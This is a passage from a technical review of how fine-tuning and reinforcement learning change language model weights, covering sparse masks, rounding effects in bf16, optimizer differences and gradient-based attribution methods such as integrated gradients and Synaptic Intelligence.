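Random masks can do much better with suitable learning rates. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) chose one random mask before training and kept it throughout. They trained OPT language models on 11 tasks with 1,000 examples each, and tuned the learning rate separately for each density.

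| Model | All weights | Random 0.1% | Random 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 62.4 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.2 | 70.9 | 66.7 |
| OPT-13B | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.2 |

The best learning rate for the sparsest masks was as high as 0.1, a rate at which other methods diverged. A random mask that fails at the usual learning rate may therefore fail because that rate is too low for it. How well random masks work also depends on the task. With the full training set for MultiRC, a reading task, OPT-1.3B scored 81.2% with all its weights trainable, 80.1% with a random 0.1% of them trainable and 72.2% with a random 0.001%.

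In *TRACE*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2026) choose which weights to train after a short trial run. They fine-tune the original model on each task for one epoch, then score each weight by combining the size of its change with the Fisher diagonal. An alternative score favours changes whose direction differs from those for other tasks. They then train the model on the tasks in sequence, updating only the top-scoring 5% of weights for each task. The main omission is a comparison with randomly chosen weights.

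Han and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, training them on mathematics, then medicine, then coding. For each model, TRACE's average score was 2.6 to 17.0 points higher than the best competing method's. The table shows the averages for LLaMA3-8B.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on all tasks together | 36.3 |
| Full fine-tuning on one task after another | 27.5 |
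| LoRA on one task after another | 46.3 |
| TRACE, weight change and Fisher diagonal | 58.1 |
| TRACE, weight change alone | 56.7 |
| TRACE, Fisher diagonal alone | 56.2 |
| TRACE, difference in direction | 63.3 |

Updating few weights clearly helped, but it is less clear that updating these particular weights did. Using only the weight change or only the Fisher diagonal lowered performance by less than 2 points, while the average ranged from 53.0 to 62.3 depending on the order of the tasks. The share of weights updated mattered much more than the choice between these measures, with an average of 55.2 at 1%, 49.9 at 30% and 27.5 at 100%. Freezing most of the model might therefore account for much of the gain. The comparison also lacks scores for the models before fine-tuning, so TRACE may partly be preserving abilities they already had.

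The published importance maps are also coarser than the phrase "task-specific parameters" suggests, showing one value per matrix or normalization layer. The direction score has to apply to groups of weights because the cosine similarity between two single numbers can only be 1 or −1. Han and colleagues transferred the selection from LLaMA3-8B to the matching parts of Qwen2.5-14B and got an average of 76.3, versus 75.3 using Qwen's own trial runs. They see this as evidence that different models share a functional blueprint, but the transfer would also work if many reasonable selections performed about equally well.

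### Setting weights or neurons to zero

When Yu and colleagues randomly dropped 10% of WizardMath-13B's weights, rather than 10% of the changes fine-tuning had made to them, its GSM8K score fell from 64.2% to 0.4%. This doesn't show where the model's mathematical skill lies, because the model relies on its pretrained weights for almost everything, including producing readable text. To show that, an ablation would have to harm mathematical skill much more than other abilities.

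*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a 2023 study of a toy language model, examined records of training and then checked them with ablation. The researchers used SGD to train a three-layer model with 12.2 million weights from scratch on Wikipedia text. They recorded how much each training example moved each weight, which took 882 GB, after finding that the total change for each batch was too noisy to connect with the text. They then took the largest changes at each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them.

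Many weights of one neuron in the last layer changed sharply on examples containing the word "war". The researchers set this neuron to zero and looked at 232 places where the model predicted "war" before or after the change. The prediction changed in 56% of them. In the published examples, the model predicted "war" only after the neuron was set to zero, so the neuron seems to have been suppressing this prediction. The experiment shows that the neuron affects whether the model predicts "war", but not that the model needs the neuron to predict it.

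Zeroing the same neuron also changed 57% of the predictions involving "film" and 52% of those involving "road", so the effect was not specific to "war". A neuron linked to sports words had a weaker effect, changing about 14% of predictions involving "season". The method did worst in the first layer, where zeroing one neuron affected predictions of 330 different words, but the training records had flagged only eight of them.

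The researchers couldn't find the "war" neuron from activations alone, because it was not among the most or least active neurons when they ran the model on that word. The training records therefore provided information that this simple test missed. But the model has only about 1,200 neurons of this kind, so one could zero each in turn to see whether the flagged neurons affect their words more than other neurons do. The results also may not carry over to fine-tuning with Adam.

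Ablation can provide stronger evidence in larger models. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed groups of attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, and used the resulting scores to find the heads that a capability needs. Removing as few as five heads reduced performance on the capability by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. This is evidence that the finished model needs those heads specifically for that capability, but it doesn't show which weights fine-tuning changed to produce the capability.

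Finding information about a skill in one part of a model doesn't show that the skill depends on that part. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes a test of the residual stream positions where a simple classifier could best read an earlier skill. Replacing the values at up to 256 of these positions with their averages left the skill's accuracy unchanged in all 32 cases. The model may have had the same information elsewhere, or may not have used it at those positions.

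Developers could instead train a model so that a specific part of it is necessary for the new behaviour. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes concentrating the behaviour in a sparse part of the model and keeping everything else in its original state, so that removing that part's contribution removes the behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because it leaves changes throughout the model.

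### Why many masks can each be enough

A task usually imposes far fewer requirements than a model has weights. The two-weight model has only one, a + b = 3, so changing either weight is enough. If a larger task imposes a hundred requirements on the model's outputs, many different sets of a few hundred weights may be able to meet them, provided the weights can move far enough. With fewer weights, each has to move further, which fits Xu and Zhang's finding that sparser masks need higher learning rates and end up further from the starting point. Many different sets of weights also seem to work in reinforcement learning. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) found that nearly all of 20 random 1% masks did at least as well as full training, although they shared hardly any weights.

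A second source of redundancy in fully fine-tuned models is that many weight changes push the outputs in the same direction, so different samples of these changes can have nearly the same total effect. This may also be why the two masks in the OTA merging study preserved the same skills while favouring nearly opposite parts of the attention layers.

Little overlap between two masks is weak evidence that two skills occupy different places. Panigrahi and colleagues' masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, but two random masks at a density of 0.01% would also share only about 0.01% of their weights. Even two searches for the same task might find mostly different weights, so one would need to repeat the search for each task and check whether its masks overlap more with each other than with those for other tasks. The grafts' effects are better evidence of specificity, because a graft that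 improves one task but not another has a task-specific effect, whichever weights it contains.

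## How much of the pattern comes from the training setup rather than the task?

Two fine-tuning runs can change many of the same weights even when the model learns different things in each, because the number format, learning rate and optimizer all affect which changes appear. The best-studied case is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Most weights seem not to change at all during this training, and the ones that do partly overlap between runs. Much of this pattern may come from rounding and from how large the weights already were, rather than from what the model learned.

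### Sparse changes after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared released models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes were spread fairly evenly across layers and matrices, except that normalization layers hardly changed.

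They then repeated the training from the same starting model, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. They did this with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and with PRIME, which also scores the steps of an answer. The restricted runs averaged slightly higher scores than full training, with 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. The final weights were also similar, with 94.0% matching those from full training to within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

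Much of that agreement is automatic, because a weight that did not change in the full run and was frozen in the restricted run has the same value in both. In the released PRIME model, 77.0% of the weights had not changed. If the share was similar in this experiment, only about 59% of the weights trained in the restricted run ended up within 0.00001 of their values from the full run. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but at the learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight needs about 200 full steps in one direction to move that far.

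The equal accuracy isn't specific to these weights either. In small Qwen models, Adewuyi and colleagues matched the accuracy of full training by updating only a random 1% of the weights, with a learning rate 100 times higher than for full training. Performance collapsed only when fewer than about 0.01% of the weights were trainable.

Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% that Mukherjee and colleagues expected by chance. The overlap was still above chance when the seed, data and algorithm all differed.

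### How rounding hides small changes

Most of these models store their weights in bf16, which has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.00006 apart near 0.01. An update to a weight w therefore changes the stored value only if it is larger than roughly |w|/256.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, which they trained on mathematics using reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 0.000003. A step of that size changes a bf16 weight only if the weight is below about 0.0008 in magnitude. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in these models are larger, so they should stay unchanged. The measured share was higher, at about 99% after each step,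 which may be partly because Adam's steps are usually much smaller than the full learning rate.

About 99% of the gradients were non-zero. This contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues, who had inferred from the stored weights that most weights receive no gradient.

Miahi and Belilovsky also found that higher learning rates made more changes visible, as the rounding explanation predicts, though training became unstable above about 0.000005. The share of unchanged weights also fell, from nearly 100% to about 98%, as the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of each run. It then recovered to between 99% and 99.5% at a constant learning rate, which they attribute to Adam's two averages settling.

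These figures describe single steps, but a mask is usually made by comparing the weights at the start and end of a run. Standard training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small steps accumulate, and rounds it to bf16 for each computation. A weight of 0.01 that takes full steps of 0.000003 in one direction should change its bf16 value within about 13 steps. If its bf16 value looks unchanged after hundreds of steps, its updates must have been small or mostly cancelled out.

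The noise calculation from the section on update size shows how strongly this depends on the learning rate. Over K steps at learning rate η, a weight whose gradient is pure noise typically moves about η√K, while one with a constant gradient moves ηK. The table gives both distances for 1,000 steps. A weight of 0.01 needs to move no more than about 0.00003 for its bf16 value to change.

| Learning rate | Movement with pure noise | Movement with a constant gradient |
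|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 0.000016 | 0.0005 |
| 0.000003 | 0.000095 | 0.003 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00032 | 0.01 |

At the lowest learning rate, rounding would hide most of the noise but keep the steady change. At the highest, noise alone would visibly change nearly every weight of this size. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher learning rates than reinforcement learning, as Miahi and Belilovsky note, so some of the difference between the two may come from the learning rate rather than the training method.

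Rounding also permanently discards updates that are too small when training keeps no 32-bit copy of the weights. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that direct bf16 updates need larger learning rates to compensate. In that setup, the number format affects what the model learns as well as which changes are visible. Conversely, Miahi and Belilovsky cite an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) in which training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminated the sparsity.

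### How many weights really stayed the same?

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Adjacent bf16 values below about 0.002 are closer together than that, so the rule missed real changes in small weights. Their results with a much stricter tolerance show how much the choice of tolerance matters.

| Released model | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
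|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7b-kto | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Base-SFT-SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | 68.5% | 68.1% |

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value is identical before and after training. By this test, 36% to 92% of the weights in a newer set of models were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning still changed more of the weights, but there are exceptions to this pattern. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two models that developers had produced from the same starting model by supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. One kept 12% of its weights unchanged and the other kept 60%.

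Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause of sparse updates is training on text that the model was already likely to write. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case and 69% in another, while DPO on unfamiliar data left less than 8% unchanged. They reason that familiar text requires little change. But Adam removes most of the effect of gradient size, so smaller gradients alone wouldn't produce much smaller steps. The explanation is more plausible if familiar text gives less consistent gradients. Some of these models also come from different projects and may have used different learning rates.

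### Is there a real preference behind the rounding?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the changes look sparse, and they found that most of the sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. But they argue that rounding amplifies a real bias, set by the pretrained weights, toward changing certain parts of a model. They point out that their software keeps Adam's averages in 32-bit precision and conclude that precision alone can't explain the sparsity. However, at a low enough learning rate, noise that mostly cancels would also leave many weights unchanged, which weakens their argument.

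Their main evidence is that different runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model with different data and algorithms. In one middle block, of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, 55% to 60% changed in both, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along rows or columns, which appeared early in training and persisted.

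Both studies computed chance overlap as if every weight in the model or matrix were equally likely to change. Rounding makes small weights much more likely to show a change, so even two unrelated runs would share many of them. If p is the share of weights of a given size that change in a run, the expected overlap is

(average of p²) / (average of p)

where both averages are over all weights. Suppose 20% of the weights are so small that 90% of them change in any run, while 23.4% of the rest change. In total, 36.7% of the weights change, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, but the overlap expected by chance is 56%. The observed 60.5% would then be only slightly higher. These shares are invented, so they don't show that size explains the overlap, only that it could. A matched random baseline would show how much is left to explain.

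Zhu and colleagues found that changes fell on small weights more often than chance and on "principal" weights less often. They identified the principal weights by rebuilding each matrix from its few strongest patterns and taking the largest entries. When they excluded principal weights that were small in the original matrix, the overlap with the changes fell further. Rounding would produce the same result, though, because the exclusion leaves only larger weights.

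They also rotated the value and output matrices in two layers, and shuffled the attention heads in one of them, in a way that doesn't change what the model computes. When they trained this model, the overlap with an unaltered run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. So the pattern depends on the particular weights in a layer, not only on the training data. But the rotation also changed the size of the weight at each position, and the shuffle moved weights to new positions, so a mask that depended only on rounding would have lost its overlap too.

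The most useful evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained with fixed masks chosen from the pretrained weights alone. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights that training could change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Not principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
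| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Small weights did about a point better than a random mask that contained more weights, and principal weights did worst. This suggests that the pretrained weights partly indicate which weights are easiest to train. However, the differences are modest, and rounding may contribute to them. At the learning rate of 0.000001, updates to a large weight have to accumulate over many steps before its rounded value changes. Repeating the comparison in 32-bit precision would remove this disadvantage for large weights.

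The experiments show that rounding produces most of the visible sparsity and that the changed positions depend partly on the starting model. They don't yet show whether weight size alone explains this dependence or whether training also tends to update certain weights for a deeper reason.

Even with a real preference for certain positions, two runs may learn different things there. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of models, each pair trained with reinforcement learning from a shared starting model. In nearly every layer, the two models' changes were close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity near zero. One of these models was also among Zhu and colleagues' five. So runs can change many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions. When they do, the shared positions are better evidence about the starting model than about the skill. A layer has millions of weights, though,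 so even a cosine slightly above zero could reflect some real agreement.

### Small weights and late layers

Small weights can stand out for reasons besides rounding. Zhou and colleagues found that large gradients tend to fall on small weights during fine-tuning. When they trained an image model from scratch, the same pattern developed gradually, so it seems to come from training in general rather than from a particular new task. The pattern is far from exact, since the smallest 10% of the weights didn't include all of the 0.001% with the largest gradients.

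Scores based on the size of m or v may therefore favour small weights even without any influence from the task. Adam's division of m by √v removes much of this bias from U, but rounding brings it back if the mask is based on changes in the bf16 weights.

Depth can also create a pattern. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned 15 models in 240 runs and measured how much their activations changed at seven depths. In 189 of the 190 ordinary runs, the change increased towards the output. To test whether larger updates in late layers caused this, Billa rescaled the updates after every step so that each layer moved by 0.1% of its overall weight size. The table shows the slope of the change with depth in some of these runs. A positive slope means more change near the output.

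| Model and training objective | Slope, ordinary updates | Slope, equalized updates |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, predicting masked words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2 medium, predicting the next word | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 medium, telling texts apart (SimCSE) | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| CodeGen-350M, predicting the next word | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m, predicting the next word | 0.131 | 0.000 |

Billa counted 12 of 20 cases in which the slope remained positive. Update size therefore explains the whole pattern in some models and little of it in others. The ordinary runs in the table also used lower learning rates for earlier layers, which favours change near the output, but the pattern appeared with a uniform learning rate too.

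A late layer's activations reflect changes to its own weights and to those of every earlier layer, so the change in activations can grow with depth even if all the layers' weights change equally. A rising slope therefore doesn't show that the late layers' weights changed most, and Billa's results are compatible with the even spread of weight changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

### What happens with a different optimizer

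Adam also affects the pattern of updates, partly because it depends on the coordinate system. It rescales each weight's step separately, while Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, rescales whole patterns in the matrix, called singular directions, so that all of them get nearly equal steps (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026).

A matrix of four weights can show the difference. Suppose the gradients stay at 2 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. The gradient matrix then combines two patterns, one three times as strong as the other. The table shows the relative size of each optimizer's steps.

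| Optimizer | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Adam | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

With identical gradients, a map of the largest updates would mark all four weights equally under Adam but only two of them under Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes this as a difference in how the optimizers measure the size of an update. Adam uses the largest change in any single weight, while Muon uses the largest effect the update can have on an input of fixed length.

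The difference also affects how a matrix develops during training. According to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), AdamW builds up structure over many steps that each contain few patterns, while Muon can write all the patterns in a single step. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* links these tendencies to a mismatch problem when developers use Muon to fine-tune a model pretrained with Adam.

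A map from one optimizer may therefore not apply to another. In the earlier grafting experiments, sparse grafts worked much better after fine-tuning with SGD than with AdamW. Miahi and Belilovsky caution that their sparsity results may not hold for Muon. One could test this directly by fine-tuning the same model on the same data with Adam and Muon, using several seeds for each. If masks from different optimizers overlapped as much as masks from different seeds of the same optimizer, the choice of optimizer would matter little for the map.

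### Rewriting a model without changing what it does

Some scores can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't, because different weights can compute the same thing. LoRA is a simple case. For any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

so B and A can be replaced by BM and M⁻¹A without any effect on the output. Suppose B has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), with lengths 1 and 2. If M multiplies the first column by 4 and leaves the second alone, the rows become (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the first row is now the longer one. The row lengths of B, which EDIT's map closely resembles under simple training conditions, are therefore not a unique property of the finished adapter.

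The problem may be smaller in practice because training starts from a random A. With EDIT's dimensions, A has 128 random rows of 4,096 numbers, which are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. If A stays close to its starting values, the length of each row of BA is a constant times the length of the matching row of B, to within about 18%. Using the row lengths of BA avoids the problem.

Full models can be rewritten in a similar way. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by b, sets negative results to zero and multiplies the rest by a. Making b ten times larger and a ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged. The table applies this rescaling to a fixed pair of models, in which fine-tuning raised a from 2 to 2.4 and b from 1 to 1.2. For simplicity, it uses a constant gradient for each weight, so v is the gradient squared.

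| Quantity | a, original | b, original | a, rescaled | b, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change, \|Δ\| | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Gradient size | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × Δ (size) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Δ²v | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |

Ranking by |Δ| puts a above b in the original pair and far below b in the rescaled pair, although both pairs behave identically. Neither gradient times Δ nor Δ²v changes, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. This is a good reason to prefer them to |Δ| when comparing weights from different layers, but it doesn't prove that they identify the weights that matter for the task.

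The result holds only for a fixed pair of models. Rescaling the model before fine-tuning could change all the scores. Adam would still move each weight by up to about one learning rate per step, whatever the weight's new size, so the run would follow a different path and could produce a different model.

Rescaling weights before reinforcement learning could help settle whether rounding determines which weight changes are visible. One could multiply a layer's value matrix by eight and divide its output matrix by eight without changing the model's behaviour. Unlike a rotation, this keeps every weight in its place and preserves the relative sizes within each matrix. If rounding determines which changes are visible, far fewer should appear in the value matrix and far more in the output matrix. If the same positions still change within each matrix as without the rescaling, even after matching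 for weight size, that would be better evidence that training favours those positions than overlap alone.

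## What do gradient-based attribution methods measure that update size does not?

Update size measures how far or how consistently a weight moved. Gradient-based attribution estimates how much the loss changes by multiplying a distance by a gradient. The estimate therefore includes the gradient size, which Adam divides out of its updates. But the simplest estimates can be wrong by a large factor, and the easiest one to record during training measures mainly noise.

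### The estimated cost of removing a weight

If a weight w has gradient g and changes by a small amount d, the loss changes by about g × d. Setting the weight to zero means d = −w, so the estimated change in loss is −gw. Undoing its fine-tuning update Δ means d = −Δ, so the estimate is −gΔ.

SNIP, a method that prunes a network before training it, ranks weights by the absolute value of gw. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a variant that recomputes this score at every training step, so a weight can enter or leave the important set.

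The estimate can be useful for a single training step, because each weight moves very little in one step. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified form of it to predict how training on one example would change a language model's other answers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 5% of GSM8K examples with the best predicted effect. The model scored 63.6%, compared with 61.0% when trained on a random 5%.

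Removing a weight or undoing a whole fine-tuning run is a much larger change. The two-weight model from the first section shows what can go wrong. Its output is (a + b)x and the target is 3x. Fine-tuning moves a from 2 to 2.5 and b from 0 to 0.5, which reduces the loss at x = 1 from 0.5 to 0.

| Change to the model | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning both weights | −1 | −0.5 |
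| Resetting a afterwards | 0 | 0.125 |
| Resetting both afterwards | 0 | 0.5 |
| Setting a to zero afterwards | 0 | 3.125 |
| Setting b to zero afterwards | 0 | 0.125 |

The estimate for fine-tuning is twice the actual fall because the gradient shrinks as the weights approach their target. After fine-tuning, the gradient is zero, so all the estimates are zero too. This problem is known as saturation. The weights also interact, so resetting both does four times as much damage as resetting one.

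Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) partly avoid saturation in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* by squaring the estimate on each batch before averaging, so that positive and negative gradients don't cancel. Their scores for whole filters (small blocks of weights in an image network) had a rank correlation above 93% with the measured effect of removing each filter. Summing gw (gradient times weight) over a large group of weights before squaring gave a very low correlation, because gradients average out near the end of training.

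For a single weight, the average of (gw)² over batches is w² times the average squared batch gradient. This is essentially the w²v score that Jang and colleagues used for pruning, except that the squared gradient is averaged over a few dozen batches instead of Adam's longer window. The successful version of gradient × weight is therefore much more like v than like the signed estimate it starts from.

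### Integrated gradients between two models

Instead of using the gradient at one end of fine-tuning, we can average it along the straight line between the two models. If θ₀ is the list of all weights before fine-tuning and Δ the list of their changes, the integrated gradient of weight i is

IGᵢ = Δᵢ × average of gᵢ(θ₀ + αΔ) for α from 0 to 1

In the two-weight model, the gradient for each weight rises steadily from −1 to 0 along the line, so its average is −0.5. Each weight moved by 0.5, so its score is 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. The two scores add up to −0.5, which is the actual change in loss. The scores add up to the change in loss for any smooth loss, apart from the error of averaging over a limited number of points.

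A weight's score still doesn't predict how much the loss changes if we reset only that weight. Resetting weight a raises the loss by 0.125, half the size of its score. The other half is a's share of the improvement that depends on both weights changing.

In *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared this method with update size. They trained an image network to enlarge clean pictures, then fine-tuned it with Adam to handle blur and noise as well. They computed integrated gradients using 100 points between the two models. To find filters specific to blur, they subtracted the average absolute score on noisy images from that on blurry ones, and they did the reverse for noise. After this subtraction, the scores no longer add up to the change in loss, but they distinguish the filters that handle blur from those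 that handle noise.

The table compares ways of choosing 1% of the filters. The middle columns show how much the output changed when Xie and colleagues reset the chosen filters to their old values. The last column shows image quality in decibels, where higher is better, after they started again from the old model and trained only the filters chosen for blur.

| Filters chosen by | Output change, blurry images (× 0.001) | Output change, noisy images (× 0.001) | Quality after training only these, blurry images |
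|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over weights | 6.68 | 6.62 | 28.0 |
| Weight change, \|Δ\| | 0.18 | 0.49 | 26.8 |
| Random choice | 0.07 | 0.04 | 27.0 |
| All filters | – | – | 29.2 |

Resetting the filters with the highest integrated gradients for blur had 37 times as much effect on blurry images as resetting those that had moved most. After the first reset, the network stopped removing blur but still removed noise. Training only the filters that had moved most worked no better than training random ones. Ranking filters by how far they moved (|Δ|) gives a single mask for both skills, which puts it at some disadvantage, but resetting the filters in that mask had little effect on either skill.

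This is strong evidence against using |Δ| in that network. It would be stronger with random masks matched by layer, because the filters for blur were concentrated in the later layers. A large change in output also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of quality, though the published images suggest that it did here.

Newer methods use the same idea but test it less directly. In *Restoring without Forgetting*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use 50 points on the line to choose which filters to adapt for each new image-restoration task. They report better results than LoRA-style training with about a tenth as many added parameters, but their method also changes how the chosen filters learn. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) extends integrated gradients to score parameters while fine-tuning large models.

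### Adding up contributions during training

The straight line is only one route between two models. The contributions to the fall in loss described in the first section (sums of gradient × step) follow the route training took. The total change in loss is the same for every route, but how it is split between the weights depends on the route. If training had moved weight a to its final value before moving weight b, a's contribution would have been 0.375 and b's 0.125. Two identical models can therefore have different maps because training moved their weights in a different order.

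*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* uses these contributions to protect old skills. It scores each weight by dividing its total contribution by Δ² (plus a small constant), then penalizes later changes to weights with high scores. If the loss is quadratic in a weight and has curvature H, moving the weight by Δ to its best value lowers the loss by ½HΔ². Dividing by Δ² leaves ½H, a measure of sensitivity, so the score is meant to show how much a future change to the weight would raise the loss.

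In *LCA* (Loss Change Allocation), Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the contributions more accurately. They computed each gradient on the whole training set and averaged it over the start, middle and end of every step, giving the middle four times the weight of either end. On four small image networks trained with Adam, the contributions summed to within 0.1% of the total change in loss. Using only the gradient at the start of each step overstated the fall in loss by 75% to 973%, even with all the training data. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applies the method to translation models but defines contributions using only the gradient at the start of each step.

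These contributions show whether a weight's movement raised or lowered the loss, which update size does not. In Lan and colleagues' runs with Adam, only 50% to 56% of the weights that affected the loss lowered it at a typical step. In one network, the first layer's movements together raised the loss over the full run.

Freezing a layer whose changes raise the loss doesn't necessarily improve training. When the same network was trained with SGD, changes to its first and last layers both raised the loss. Freezing the last layer improved the result, but freezing the first did not, because nearby layers then contributed less. So even an accurate account of one training run isn't enough to predict how a different run would have gone.

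### Three weights, four rankings

An example shows how far these scores can disagree. Suppose Adam trains three weights for 1,000 steps without weight decay, and all three finish at 0.5. The learning rate is 0.00003 for the first 500 steps and 0.00001 for the rest. The table gives absolute values, and its last two rows use each weight's average gradient.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.001 at every step | 1 for 500 steps, then 0 | Averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1.33 |
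| Average of U | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weight change, \|Δ\| | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Gradient × weight at the end | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of gradient × step | 0.00002 | 0.015 | 0.012 |

The four rankings are:

- Average of U: A, C, B
- Weight change: A, B, C
- Gradient × weight: C, A, B
- Sum of gradient × step: B, C, A

A ranks first on both measures of movement, although its movement barely lowered the loss. B has a larger weight change than C because B moved only while the learning rate was high. B's movement also lowered the loss the most, but gradient × weight ranks B last because its gradient had vanished by the end.

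### Why Synaptic Intelligence works

The sums in the example use the average gradient, but an ordinary training step uses only the gradient from its own batch. Synaptic Intelligence multiplies that gradient by the step it helped to produce, so the same noise appears in both factors. "Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence" acknowledges that noisy gradients usually make the method's estimates of each weight's contribution too large.

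Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, showed that this inflates the score on average. Let g be the gradient on all the data and s the noise from one batch, which averages zero. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the step is −(g + s), so its true contribution to the fall in loss is g(g + s) to first order, which averages g². Using the batch's own gradient instead of g gives (g + s)², which averages g² plus the variance of the noise.

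With Adam, the latest gradient makes up a tenth of the first moment. If noise dominates, the recorded contribution of one step is therefore about

0.1 × η(g + s)² / √v

The average of (g + s)² is roughly v, so the total is roughly proportional to v/√v = √v. Synaptic Intelligence is therefore close to the square root of the Fisher diagonal.

We can add a fourth weight, D, whose gradient is pure noise with a standard deviation of 10. Its movements would have no consistent effect on the loss as a result, but its recorded contribution would still be about 0.02, higher than that of A, B or C.

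Benzing found that the noise part of the score was five to six times as large as the rest in a small image network. He then tested each part separately by using it to protect earlier tasks during new training. The table gives average accuracy in percent on two standard sets of image tasks.

| Score used for protection | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2 | 74.4 |
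| Noise part only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| Without the noise part | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| √v | 97.3 | 74.1 |

The noise part of the score worked as well alone as the full score did, and removing it made the results worse. With batches of 2,048 examples, which reduce the noise, Synaptic Intelligence's accuracy on Split CIFAR fell to 70.0%, while a version of Benzing's method adapted to large batches reached 74.4%. The success of Synaptic Intelligence is therefore evidence for protecting sensitive weights rather than for assigning credit along the training path.

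This matters for fine-tuning because its gradients may be just as noisy. If a weight's average gradient is a fifth of the gradient's standard deviation, close to the typical ratio estimated earlier for Adam, the recorded contribution would be about 3.5 times the true one. Logging gradient × step in the usual way may add little information beyond √v, which Adam already stores. Benzing removes the bias from noise by computing the gradient on a second, independent batch. The error from assuming that the loss changes linearly over each step remains.

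### Movement away from zero

*Movement Pruning* (2020) uses gradients during fine-tuning to choose which weights to keep. It keeps weights that are moving away from zero and removes those moving towards it. Pruning by size instead keeps the weights furthest from zero, but weights stay close to their pretrained values during fine-tuning, so their size reveals little about the new task.

A gradient step moves a weight w away from zero when w and its gradient g have opposite signs, so adding up −gw over the run gives a score for this movement. Update size doesn't show whether a weight moved toward or away from zero. A weight that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same |Δ| as one that falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but their movement scores have opposite signs.

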